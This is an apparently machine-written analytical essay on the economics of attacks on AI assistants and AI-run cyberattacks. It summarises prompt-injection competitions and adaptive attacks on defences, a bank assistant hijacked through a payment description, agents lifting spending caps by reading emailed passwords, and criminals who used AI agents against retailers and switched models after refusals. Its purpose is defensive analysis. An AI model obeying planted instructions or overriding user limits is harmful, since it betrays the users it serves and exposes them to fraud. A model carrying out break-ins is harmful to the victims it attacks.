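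Developers can retrain a model on examples of hidden instructions to make it less likely to obey similar ones, but this doesn't guarantee that it will ignore instructions nobody has tried. Retraining can also change behaviour that the developer wanted to keep. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is more robust to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6. In tests of cybersecurity requests to Anthropic's coding agent, Sonnet 5 also refuses malicious requests much more reliably, but it wrongly refuses more legitimate ones.

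Blocking a particular wording is faster but covers less. A filter that removes "ignore previous instructions" won't catch a polite note saying company policy now requires an extra step. The attacker can keep rewriting the note, and the filter can't block every sentence about company policy without also blocking legitimate ones.

### Google's continuous process

Gavish (2026), who works on AI security at Google, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on." Google staff look for new attacks on the Gemini assistant in products such as Gmail and Docs through their own testers, automated tools, the company's bug bounty and public reports.

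If an outside researcher reports a document that makes Gemini reveal private data, Google's staff first reproduce the attack and check that it is new to them. They record the technique and the possible harm in a catalogue and assign the problem to a team. Software called Simula then generates variants of the attack, some for training defences and others for testing them.

Google then updates several kinds of defence. Fixed rules are the quickest to change, such as asking the user to confirm an action, removing suspicious links or restricting which tools Gemini can use one after another. Staff can change these through settings, and can block a known piece of text while they work on a broader defence. Retraining the models that detect attacks takes longer. Google also rewrites the instructions for its language-model defences and trains Gemini itself to ignore commands in the material it reads.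 Finally, it simulates attacks with and without each new defence to measure its effect.

Gavish reports that training Gemini this way has reduced the success rate of attacks, but gives no figures. The tests also use variants of attacks Google already knows about, so they can't show how well the defences would handle a new kind of attack.

### The effect of repeated tries

A developer who can lower the success rate but not bring it to zero has to worry about the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, it fails with probability 1 − s. The chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − s)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

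1 − (1 − s)^N

| Success rate per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

By this measure, a developer who cuts the success rate tenfold gains nothing if the number of attempts also rises tenfold. A growing product can therefore have steadily better defences and still be about as likely to suffer a successful attack.

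Real attack attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker sends the same message to the same model 1,000 times, the attempts may all work or all fail. At an average success rate of 0.1%, 1,000 attempts produce one success on average, whether or not they are correlated. But independent attempts would produce at least one success 63% of the time, while perfectly correlated attempts would produce 1,000 successes 0.1% of the time and none otherwise. When millions of users share one model, correlation makes a successful attack less likely but lets it affect many more of them.

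Banning attackers makes a bigger difference. If the developer detects 1% of failed attempts and permanently bans whoever made them, an attacker who succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has only about a 9% chance of ever succeeding. If the developer detects 10%, the chance falls to about 1%. Bans work best against jailbreaks, because the attacker needs an account. They do little against someone who plants instructions on a web page. That attacker may also be able to practise on their own copy of the assistant before publishing anything.

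### Attacks for prizes

Public competitions run by Gray Swan provide the largest sets of attempted attacks on AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, made an agent break its rules. Every model failed at least once in every type of test. Participants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid instructions in material that the agent read, but in only 5.7% when they typed instructions directly to the agent.

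Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later competition that covered only hidden instructions. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 3.2% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate is close to that of the first competition, but the models, tasks and definition of success had changed, so the comparison doesn't show whether agents had improved.

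Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants didn't seem to be running out of attacks that worked. But the successes were unevenly spread. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 7 scenarios should have had no successful attacks, but 24 had none. Some of these may have had few attempts, because participants chose which scenarios to attack, but some scenarios were probably also much harder to attack than others. The simple formula with an average success rate overstates the risk for the harder scenarios and understates it for the easier ones.

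The participants could also see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that most criminals lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn with the agent. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a new three-week bounty for attacks on agents together with the software that companies deploy around them, which should give a better idea of how well complete products resist attacks.

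### Do defences last?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers, but they had usually tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack tool. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

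Two of the defences add text to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, known attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adapted attacks 96%. Training on a fixed set of attacks evidently taught the model to resist those attacks but did little to help it resist new ones. PIGuard, the most resistant of the separate detectors, let through 71% of adapted attacks.

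These results show that the defences could fail, but not how much an ordinary criminal would have to spend to defeat them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed attackers large amounts of computing power, and in some tests the attacker could see the detector's estimate of how likely each attempt was to be malicious. They still think detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. Under the work-averse model, this group could include most people who attack for money.

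On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while more than 500 human attackers in an online competition collectively succeeded in all of them. The 100% combines everyone's attempts, so we can infer little from it about what one person could do in a few hours.

The time experts need to break a system is a more direct measure of an attacker's effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. The institute's testers looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many harmful requests, in this case about biological weapons and similar misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

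Part of this difference is due to what attackers already knew. The testers found and used a publicly known weakness in the first system, but had to develop a new method for the second. Someone else had already done most of the work that made the 10-minute attack possible, and attacking the second system may also take less than 7 hours once a new method becomes public. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

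Developers don't protect all requests equally. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, gives the time needed to jailbreak a model as 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also describes open-weight models, which anyone can download, as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers of open-weight models can release a better version but can't patch copies people already have, so attackers can keep using an old weakness indefinitely.

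More capable models aren't reliably harder to fool. The institute found that scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks from the 2025 competition. Dziemian and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship among their 13 models, which could have been due to chance. The institute attributes most of the difference in resistance between models to how much effort developers put into defences.

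### The 2026 system cards

Since then, developers have reported considerable progress in their system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, although as an agent it resisted malicious attacks only about as well as two earlier models. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8.

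The card's testers made 200 attempts per scenario. If the percentages are rates per attempt and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would have a 98.5% chance of succeeding at least once against the older model and a 56% chance against the newer one. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than the fivefold fall in the success rate per attempt.

Later models seem to have continued the trend. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September card, notes better resistance to indirect injection. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Each company tests its own models with different methods, so the results are better for comparing one company's successive models than for comparing companies.

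An average score can also make a model look safer than it is. The security company NeuralTrust notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against injections that came through connectors, which link the model to outside services, but 0.910 against those that came through function calls, which let it run a developer's own software. An attacker who can choose between the two will use function calls.

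### A bank transfer and a spending cap

Demonstrations on financial assistants show how much developers can fix without fixing the model. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) tested the assistant of Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. By transferring two cents to a customer, they could make the assistant display a false request to log in again. The customer only had to ask about recent transactions for the request to appear in the bank's own app.

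Bunq already had filters, but they missed an instruction written to resemble an ordinary payment description. Vissers and Van hamme discussed several changes with the bank, and none of those they list requires a model that is harder to fool. The changes include showing the assistant less text from strangers, restricting links in its answers and watching for unusual behaviour. Vissers and Van hamme then confirmed that Bunq's changes had fixed the vulnerability.

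Blue41, the authors' company, sells security for AI systems, and it doesn't report how many attempts the attack took. No criminal is known to have used it. Still, each attempt costs only two cents, so by the break-even rule, the attack would be attractive if even a few customers gave up their passwords. Sending a transfer to all 20 million customers would cost €400,000 and leave a record of the sender's account each time. An attacker would therefore have reason to choose targets or use someone else's account.

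Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested whether AI models would respect limits on their spending. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that, when they could read one-time passwords in the user's email, nine of ten leading models lifted caps the user had set. This count doesn't show how often each model lifted the caps.

Raising the spending cap required a password that was supposed to prove a person had approved the change, but the agent could read the password too. A company could send the password to a device that the agent can't access. The model might still try to raise the cap, but the attempt would fail for the same reason that a forged click fails once the code checks for it. Such fixes make an agent less convenient, because it must ask its user for every password.

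### Does a new model make attackers start again?

A new model is more likely to have a quiet period if old attacks fail on it. If they still work, attackers can use what they already know, as they can with software that reuses old code.

Both competitions provide evidence that knowledge of how to attack AI systems carries over between models and scenarios. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, attacks that had worked on other models also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. In the later competition, one participant's attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

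General strategies seem to last longer than exact wordings. Text that imitates a model's own reasoning was already a common attack in the spring 2025 competition. In the later one, it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. Participants may have known about it from the earlier competition and reused it on newer models.

Many old attacks fail on new models. Dziemian and colleagues retried 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model because some of the attacks, at most 369, had been chosen for beating the older one. But even if all of those worked again on the older model, the other attacks would still have worked on it about 36% of the time, more than twice the 16% rate on its successor.

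At a 16% success rate, someone with ten old attacks for the same task would have an 83% chance that at least one worked on Gemini 3 Pro, if each attack succeeded or failed independently. The true figure is probably lower, since similar attacks tend to fail together. In the break-even rule, a new model therefore restores only part of the attacker's fixed cost, and how much depends on how much its defences differ from those of earlier models.

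It also matters whether a company switches to a stronger or a weaker model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Moving an assistant to a stronger model may therefore stop most known attacks for a while. A company that switches to a weaker model to save money could be vulnerable from the first day to attacks developed against much better defences.

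## What changes when attackers use AI themselves?

Attackers can save work by reusing an old attack or by giving the work to an AI model. Using AI in an attack is different from attacking AI. An AI agent might break into the website of a shoe shop that uses no AI, while a person might write the hidden text that fools a shopper's AI assistant. Most evidence on AI-run attacks concerns ordinary websites, so it applies to AI products mainly through the conventional code around their models.

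### Small products and individual victims

Carlini and colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (May 2025) that attackers have had to choose between attacking many targets shallowly and a few in depth. A model that can read code and adapt to what it finds might do the skilled work of a targeted attack cheaply enough to make small products and ordinary individuals worth attacking.

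To test this on small products, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model reported flaws in 54. The researchers confirmed 19 of these, three of them severe. One extension fetched its settings from a web address whose registration had lapsed, so anyone who registered the address could have changed what users saw on their bank's website. Only one developer replied to the researchers' warnings.

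The model fees came to $270, or $90 per severe flaw. If an attack worked on all 1,000 users of an extension, the attacker would have to earn 9 cents from each to cover the $90. But the attacker would also have had to weed out the false reports and write the exploit, because the model couldn't yet do either. Carlini and colleagues judged that such attacks weren't profitable at 2025 prices.

Other experiments tested how much more an attacker who had already broken in could get from each victim by using AI. The researchers used half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A conventional search tool found about 300 passwords for $1.50, while cheap language models found more than 600 for $60 to $100. A stronger model also worked out that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. Searching all the mail this way would cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, or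 $20 per employee, an attacker who found blackmail material in one mailbox in a hundred would need $2,000 from each blackmailed employee to break even. If model prices fell a hundredfold, the attacker would need only $20.

Claude could also operate software it had not seen before. It was given control of a page on a bank's website and filled in the forms for a $500 transfer, at a cost of $3. The real bank asks for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient, which would have stopped the theft. On five web servers running different software, Claude added code that recorded users' passwords, and it managed to restart four of them so the change took effect.

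### AI-run break-ins in 2026

Carlini and colleagues assumed that models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. That assumption is out of date, and developers now stage the release of the models that are best at hacking. Criminals have also used agents to carry out the step that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not.

*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Gambit reconstructed from the attacker's server. The attacker used three free agent programs: Strix to look for flaws, Cairn to exploit them, and Hermes to coordinate the work. Between 10 and 15 September 2026, he launched 105 attack projects and got into at least 27 companies, usually in less than a day. He typed only a few short instructions per target, such as "read the vulnerability report and start".

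In one attack, the agent used a flaw in a login form to read a company's database. The database held the one-time passwords protecting the accounts, so the agent could log in as an administrator. It uploaded a program through a form meant for images, took full control of the server, and found credentials on a shared drive that let it take over the company's blog. The agent varied its route from one victim to the next, which used to require a skilled person.

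The $25 in the title is the average cost of a scan, which is only the first step. Sela estimates total model fees at $12,000 to $18,000, or $440 to $670 for each of the 27 companies broken into, though the true figure is lower because the campaign had other victims. These fees leave out the operator's time and servers, but they are still tiny compared with the haul of at least 600,000 card records, all from two companies.

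The scale of the campaign is less certain than its cost. Some of Gambit's evidence comes from the agents' own claims, though many of those held up when Gambit checked them. Sela's summary mentions card-stealing code on the websites of five companies. Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, reports that Gambit confirmed the code at 19 named victims and found it on more than 100 other sites.

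In a second case, from November, the attacker looked for valuable targets before attacking. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), which summarises research by the security company SOCRadar, he screened 188 online merchants to find which payment processors received their customers' full card details. He then ran Strix against 26 payment and affiliate companies. SOCRadar has medium confidence that Cairn agents took the 737,793 cards. Ubergizmo's *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (2026) reports that eight organisations were breached through ordinary lapses such as weak database passwords, and that most of the companies scanned stayed secure.

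The $3 per target is again only part of the cost. It comes from 24 of the 28 scans, which together cost $75.77, according to *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (Faisal, 2026). Ubergizmo gives a total of $230.03, or almost $9 per company.

Both operators used Strix and Cairn with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so they may be the same person. Neither security company has identified anyone. The first operator also used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, after newer ones refused his requests. Refusals evidently didn't stop him, because he could switch to older models and to models with downloadable weights.

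We don't know what either operator earned. SOCRadar hasn't seen the November cards for sale, and only a quarter of them came with security codes. Banks also block many fraudulent payments. If AI brings in more thieves who compete for the same buyers, each card number should sell for less. Some attackers avoid having to sell stolen data by targeting payments directly. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, has warned of attacks that do this by abusing trusted business processes.

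### How much of the quiet period disappears?

By the break-even rule, an attacker needs a tenth as many exposures if AI cuts his fixed cost F to a tenth and nothing else changes. How much sooner a product becomes worth attacking depends on how fast it is growing.

Suppose a method of attack works for a month before the developer blocks it, and the product's monthly exposures double every D months. If the product starts with N₀ exposures a month and the attacker needs N*, the product becomes worth attacking after

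t = D log₂(N*/N₀)

months. Dividing N* by ten brings that date forward by D log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doubling times.

| Exposures double every | Attacks become worthwhile sooner by |
|---|---|
| Month | 3.3 months |
| 6 months | 20 months |
| Year | 3.3 years |

A chatbot that becomes famous within weeks has a short quiet period before attacks begin, so it loses little time when the threshold falls. A specialist tool that grows slowly could lose years of its quiet period, or all of it if the tool already has more exposures than the new threshold. A product that levels off at 50,000 exposures a month will attract an attacker who needs 25,000, though it would never have attracted one who needed 250,000.

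A fall in F doesn't have to lower the threshold. If the developer also uses AI and cuts the attacker's success rate tenfold, that cancels out the fall in F when attempts cost almost nothing.

### Can more layers of defence keep up?

A worm or a simple script repeats the same attack, so a defence that stops it once will usually stop it every time. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks what happens if AI makes every attempt different. Suppose a company has n layers of defence, such as a password check, a firewall and a monitor that looks for odd behaviour. Each layer fails against a given attempt with probability p, independently of the others. An attempt gets through all of them with probability pⁿ. With pⁿ as the success rate per try, the earlier formula for repeated tries gives the chance of at least one breach in N independent attempts:

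L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

When L is small, it is roughly N × pⁿ. If attempts rise a thousandfold, the company can keep L the same by adding enough layers to make pⁿ a thousand times smaller. The number of extra layers is

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(1/p)

In one of Lohn's examples, an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 0.1% chance of getting through ten layers that each fail 43% of the time. With 5,000 attempts, the chance rises to 66%, and the company needs nine more layers to bring it back to 0.1% or below. If each layer failed only 10% of the time, three more would offset the increase in attempts.

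Lohn describes this as a small increase in defence offsetting an exponential increase in attacks. The mathematics is right, but going from ten layers to nineteen is a lot of work for a real company, and he acknowledges that extra defences can slow systems down and annoy users. Improving the existing layers may be easier. With ten layers, halving each one's failure rate from 43% to about 21.5% also makes a breach about a thousand times less likely per attempt.

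Speed can matter more than the number of attempts. In another version of the model, each layer only delays the attacker while the defender tries to detect him. If λ is the rate of detection and τ is the time the attacker needs per layer, he gets through n layers undetected with probability e^(−λτn). With 20 layers and λτ equal to 1, that is about two in a billion. If the attacker becomes ten times faster and the detection rate stays the same, the probability rises to 14%. A company that reviews its alerts every morning is unlikely to stop an agent that finishes overnight.

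### Attackers who learn

An attacker who remembers which layers he has already beaten is far more dangerous. In Lohn's extreme case, each layer stops him once and then never again, so he needs only 2n attempts. More generally, a layer stops him an average of (1 − p)/p times before he first gets past it, which gives a total of

n(1 − p)/p

If each of 15 layers fails 5% of the time, an attacker who learns from his attempts needs 285 of them, compared with an average of 20¹⁵, or about 33 billion billion, without learning.

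The defender now has to catch attackers while they are learning. If every attempt carries a 5% chance of detection, an attacker has a 0.95²⁸⁵ chance, or about 1 in 2 million, of making 285 attempts undetected. Even with 100,000 such attackers, the chance that any of them succeeds stays below 5%. Doubling the number of layers would cut that chance to about 1 in 50 million.

This reassuring result depends heavily on detection. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being detected, an attacker has about a 6% chance of getting through unnoticed, and among 100,000 attackers a breach is practically certain. A developer also can't detect attackers who practise on their own copies of a product. The model further assumes that the defender repairs every broken layer after catching someone and that attackers don't share what they learn, but the subscription tools on criminal forums suggest that some attackers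 do share.

### Layers that fail together

The layers in Gambit's database example weren't independent. One flaw in the login form defeated both the password check and the one-time password, because it exposed the database where the one-time passwords were stored.

The same thing can happen when several layers rely on one AI model. Suppose an email assistant uses one copy of a model to read messages, another to check them for hidden instructions and a third to approve payments. A message that fools the first copy has a good chance of fooling the others. The table shows the chance of at least one breach in 5,000 attempts when a small share of attempts hit a blind spot common to all the layers and the rest face independent layers that each fail 43% of the time.

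| Attempts that hit the shared blind spot | 10 layers | 19 layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 79% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.3% |

If 1 attempt in 1,000 hits the blind spot, the nine extra layers add almost no protection. The company would do better to add one layer that fails for a different reason, such as a spending limit that only the user can raise from a separate device.

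Links between layers can also help the defender. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a company that has to watch several attack surfaces, meaning places where someone might get in, such as a login page or a staff inbox. If the company splits a fixed amount of monitoring among N surfaces, the attacker's advantage over a company with only one surface grows by a factor of

N/(1 + γ(N − 1))

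where γ measures how far a warning on one surface improves detection on the others. With ten surfaces, the factor is 10 if the company shares no warnings and 1.8 if γ is 0.5. It falls to 1 if every warning is fully useful everywhere.

AI-run attacks may produce plenty of warnings to share. Faisal reports that Strix made more than 40,000 tool calls in the November campaign, or about 1,400 per scan. Not all of them touched the target, but each one that did was a chance to notice the attack. Gambit and its partners also used evidence from one server to warn many companies. Bono expects too little sharing of this kind, because contributing is a burden to the company and mostly benefits others. He argues this by analogy rather than deriving it from his model. The model also leaves out the risk that, if everyone relies on a single monitoring system, they will all miss the same attacks.

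### Earlier attacks, more attacks or smaller targets?

In the 2026 cases, the clearest change is that one person can attack many more organisations with methods fitted to each, which raises the level of attacks. The cases don't yet show that attackers have moved to small targets. Gambit's victims include a Fortune 500 hospitality company and a major US airline, and no one in either case seems to have attacked a product with a few hundred users and little to steal. AI makes large targets easier to attack too, and attackers usually make more money from them.

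The November victims are closer to what Carlini and colleagues predicted. They were payment companies that few shoppers have heard of, but they held card details from many shops. iTnews' *AI agents helped steal 93,000 Australian card numbers* shows that the damage can cross borders, since none of the three processors that lost cards was described as Australian. Obscurity probably protected such companies when a skilled person had to spend days examining each one, but it protects them much less when an agent can do it for a few dollars.

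There is less evidence that attacks now begin earlier in a product's life. Neither case shows how long the victims' software had been in use, and in VulnCheck's figures for early 2026, most exploited flaws still went more than a month without a known attack. The shorter quiet period is therefore mainly a prediction of the break-even rule. It should appear first in small, slow-growing products that hold something easy to sell.

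The first AI-run attack on a start-up with an AI assistant may come from an agent that tests the login page and looks for exposed keys, just as it would on a shop's website, without trying to fool the model. The start-up can run the same kind of scan on itself with Strix, a security testing tool that anyone can use. Governments are also scanning their own systems, and iTnews reports that an AI trial in the UK found more than 1,300 flaws in government systems. But as Bono points out, defenders then have to fix the flaws without breaking anything, which takes longer than finding them.

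## Should safety be paid for before release or after attacks begin?

A start-up that is about to release an email assistant could spend $1 million on security now or keep the money until attacks begin. Attacks may never come, because the product may fail first or hold too little worth stealing. If they do come, the company will learn which weakness attackers use, but it will have to repair a product that people rely on after some of them have already lost money or private data.

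Economists have studied this choice mostly for companies that protect conventional computer systems. Their best-known model covers how much to spend but not when, though both depend on how much the company could lose.

### How much security is worth buying?

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Let v be the probability that an attack would succeed if the company spent nothing more. Let L be the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. The expected loss is then vL. Spending an amount z lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v), so the company's net gain is

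[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. One of the formulas they use is

S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how much protection the money buys. Suppose that v is 1, L is $400,000, α is 0.00001 and β is 1. The first $100,000 halves the chance of a successful attack and so saves $200,000. Another $100,000 would lower the chance only from a half to a third, which would save about $67,000. The best amount is exactly $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss.

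For this formula and one other, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Under the second formula, protecting very exposed information can cost more than it saves. With the same L and α as before, the company should spend only when v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. An assistant that obeys nearly every hidden instruction might be above this range. Its developer might do better to keep strangers' messages away from it than to make it slightly harder to fool.

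The 37% limit does not hold in general. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, kept all of the original conditions and found a formula for which the best amount to spend comes close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, it came close to 100%, because each dollar removes slightly more than a dollar of expected loss until almost no risk is left. Gordon and Loeb also assume that security has no fixed costs. If a $90,000 permission check would prevent an expected loss of $100,000, and half a check would do nothing, the company should spend 90% of the expected loss.

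Other assumptions also tend to keep the figure low. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, and they hold the probability of an attack fixed, whatever the company does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) lets attackers respond to the company and finds that the best amount to spend is generally much higher. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* extends the model over several periods and also finds that more security is worth buying.

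The 37% is also a share of the company's own expected loss. If the company expects to lose $1 million and its users expect to lose $9 million, the limit is $370,000, less than 4% of the total expected loss.

### The case for waiting

The Gordon–Loeb model covers a single moment, so the company can't choose to wait. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn addressed timing in *Information Security Expenditures and Real Options* (2003). A real option is an investment that a company can make later but doesn't have to. Waiting has value if the company might learn something that changes what it buys. *Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment* (Tatsumi and Goto, 2010) combined this approach with the Gordon–Loeb model.

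Suppose attackers could exploit an assistant in ten ways, and blocking each would cost $1 million. They will use only one, but nobody knows which. Blocking all ten before release costs $10 million. A company that waits pays $1 million for the one defence it needs, plus the cost of any damage the attack does before it is blocked. Waiting is cheaper if that damage is below $9 million. If a defence costs three times as much after release, waiting is still cheaper if the damage is below $7 million.

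Attackers who find one way blocked usually try another. Böhme and Moore (2010) model this as an "iterated weakest link". In their model, a defender has an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible attacks, each of which would cost him $25,000. The cheapest attack costs the attacker about $15,000, the next about $16,000, and so on. In each round the defender decides which attacks to block, and the attacker uses the cheapest one left if it is profitable.

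A defender who knows these costs exactly should block the 11 cheapest attacks, because the rest cost more than $25,000 and the attacker gives up. A defender who is unsure which attacks are cheapest may block the wrong ones. In the table, uncertainty is the standard deviation of the attacker's costs, and the return is the net saving as a share of security spending.

| Uncertainty | None | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
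|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences bought, only one chance to buy | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | 51.5% | 31.2% | – | – |
| Defences bought at the start, more allowed later | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Return | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |
| Rounds with an attack, more allowed later | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |

A slightly uncertain defender who can buy more later starts with 9 defences instead of 12. He suffers more attacks but gets a much better return, because he learns from each attack where to spend next. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches result from sensible spending rather than incompetence. Waiting in this model means buying fewer defences at first, and even the most uncertain defender starts with 3.

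British banks had a similar experience when they replaced signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But they didn't foresee how quickly criminals would move to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present. Many banks then began issuing devices that check PINs for online payments.

*The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) lists four conditions under which the model favours spending less at first: the defender can react later, the defender is unsure how attackers will strike, no successful attack is catastrophic, and changing the defences costs relatively little. AI developers are clearly unsure how attackers will strike, but whether they meet the other conditions depends on the product. In Böhme and Moore's example, a successful attack costs only 2.5% of the asset's value, so the defender can afford to learn from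 several attacks.

A company also learns nothing from a data theft it never discovers, though it still suffers the loss. In Böhme and Moore's model, the attacker strikes in the first round if any attack is profitable. But if real attackers ignore a product for a year because it has few users, the company learns little from them that year. By the time they attack, the product may have millions of users, and each attack the company learns from will do more damage.

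### The case for paying early

Software defects usually cost more to fix later. In a NASA survey cited by Heitzenrater and colleagues, a fix that costs 1 unit while developers are writing the requirements costs 5 to 7 during design, 10 to 26 while they build the software, 50 to 177 during testing and 100 to 1,000 once the software is in use. Waiting until after release therefore multiplies the cost by roughly 20 to 140 compared with fixing the defect during design, but by only about 2 to 6 compared with fixing it during testing.

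These figures are for ordinary defects and may be a poor guide to AI products. Some AI repairs are quick, such as blocking a known piece of malicious text. A new permission system is harder to add because other companies may have built products that depend on the old one.

Heitzenrater and colleagues added design reviews and security tests to the iterated weakest link model. With 8 reviews and 24 tests before release, the best number of defences to buy at release fell from 11 to 3. The reviews and tests make each successive attack about $3,600 more expensive than the last, instead of $1,000, so only three attacks cost less than the $25,000 that the attacker would gain. The result shows how early work could save money, but it doesn't measure actual savings. Heitzenrater and colleagues chose the formula that links reviews to attack costs, and they assumed that a fix during development can cost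 as little as a hundredth of a fix after release.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, prove that detection cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. They assume that review can't stop the harmful action before it happens, so their assumption already contains much of the conclusion. But it is realistic for some actions. If an agent sends cryptocurrency to a thief, detecting the theft a second later won't get the money back. Requiring a person to approve each payment could stop the theft, but the developer has to build in that requirement before the agent can spend money.

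The people who decide whether to wait may also not be the ones an attack harms. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (Bank of Canada, 2024) models a market where customers can't see how much companies spend on security, and finds that companies spend too little. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum standard or by making companies, rather than their customers, bear the losses. Nagaraj and Lee find a similar problem among companies whose AI agents can spread harm to one another. Each company spends too little on prevention because some of the benefit goes to the others.

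### When is it cheaper to pay now?

A simple calculation brings these arguments together. Suppose a company can pay c for a defence before release. If it waits, there is a probability p that an attack comes after T years. The company then pays k times as much for the defence and suffers damage D before the repair is finished. With a yearly discount rate r, the expected cost of waiting in today's money is

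p(kc + D)/(1 + r)^T

Paying now is cheaper if c is less than this, which means that

p > (1 + r)^T/(k + D/c)

Suppose c is $1 million, k is 3, r is 10% and T is 1 year. With damage of $2 million, the company should pay now if the chance of an attack is above 1.1/5, or 22%. With damage of $20 million, the threshold is 1.1/23, or about 5%. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

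| | Damage of $2 million | Damage of $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 22% | 4.8% |
| Early work prevents the loss only half the time | 44% | 9.6% |
| The attack would come after five years | 32% | 7.0% |
| The defence costs the same after release | 37% | 5.2% |
| The defence costs ten times as much after release | 9.2% | 3.7% |

The cost of retrofitting matters a lot only when the potential damage is small. With $20 million at stake, the company should pay for the defence now if the risk is about 5%, even if the defence would cost no more later. A developer can therefore justify early spending on its most dangerous features without relying on the uncertain NASA multiples.

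A long period without attacks is a weaker reason to delay paying for safety than it may seem. If the attack comes after five years instead of one, the threshold rises only from 22% to 32%, because the company gains only interest on its money by waiting. A later attack strengthens the case for waiting more if the company might withdraw the product before anyone attacks it, since that lowers p.

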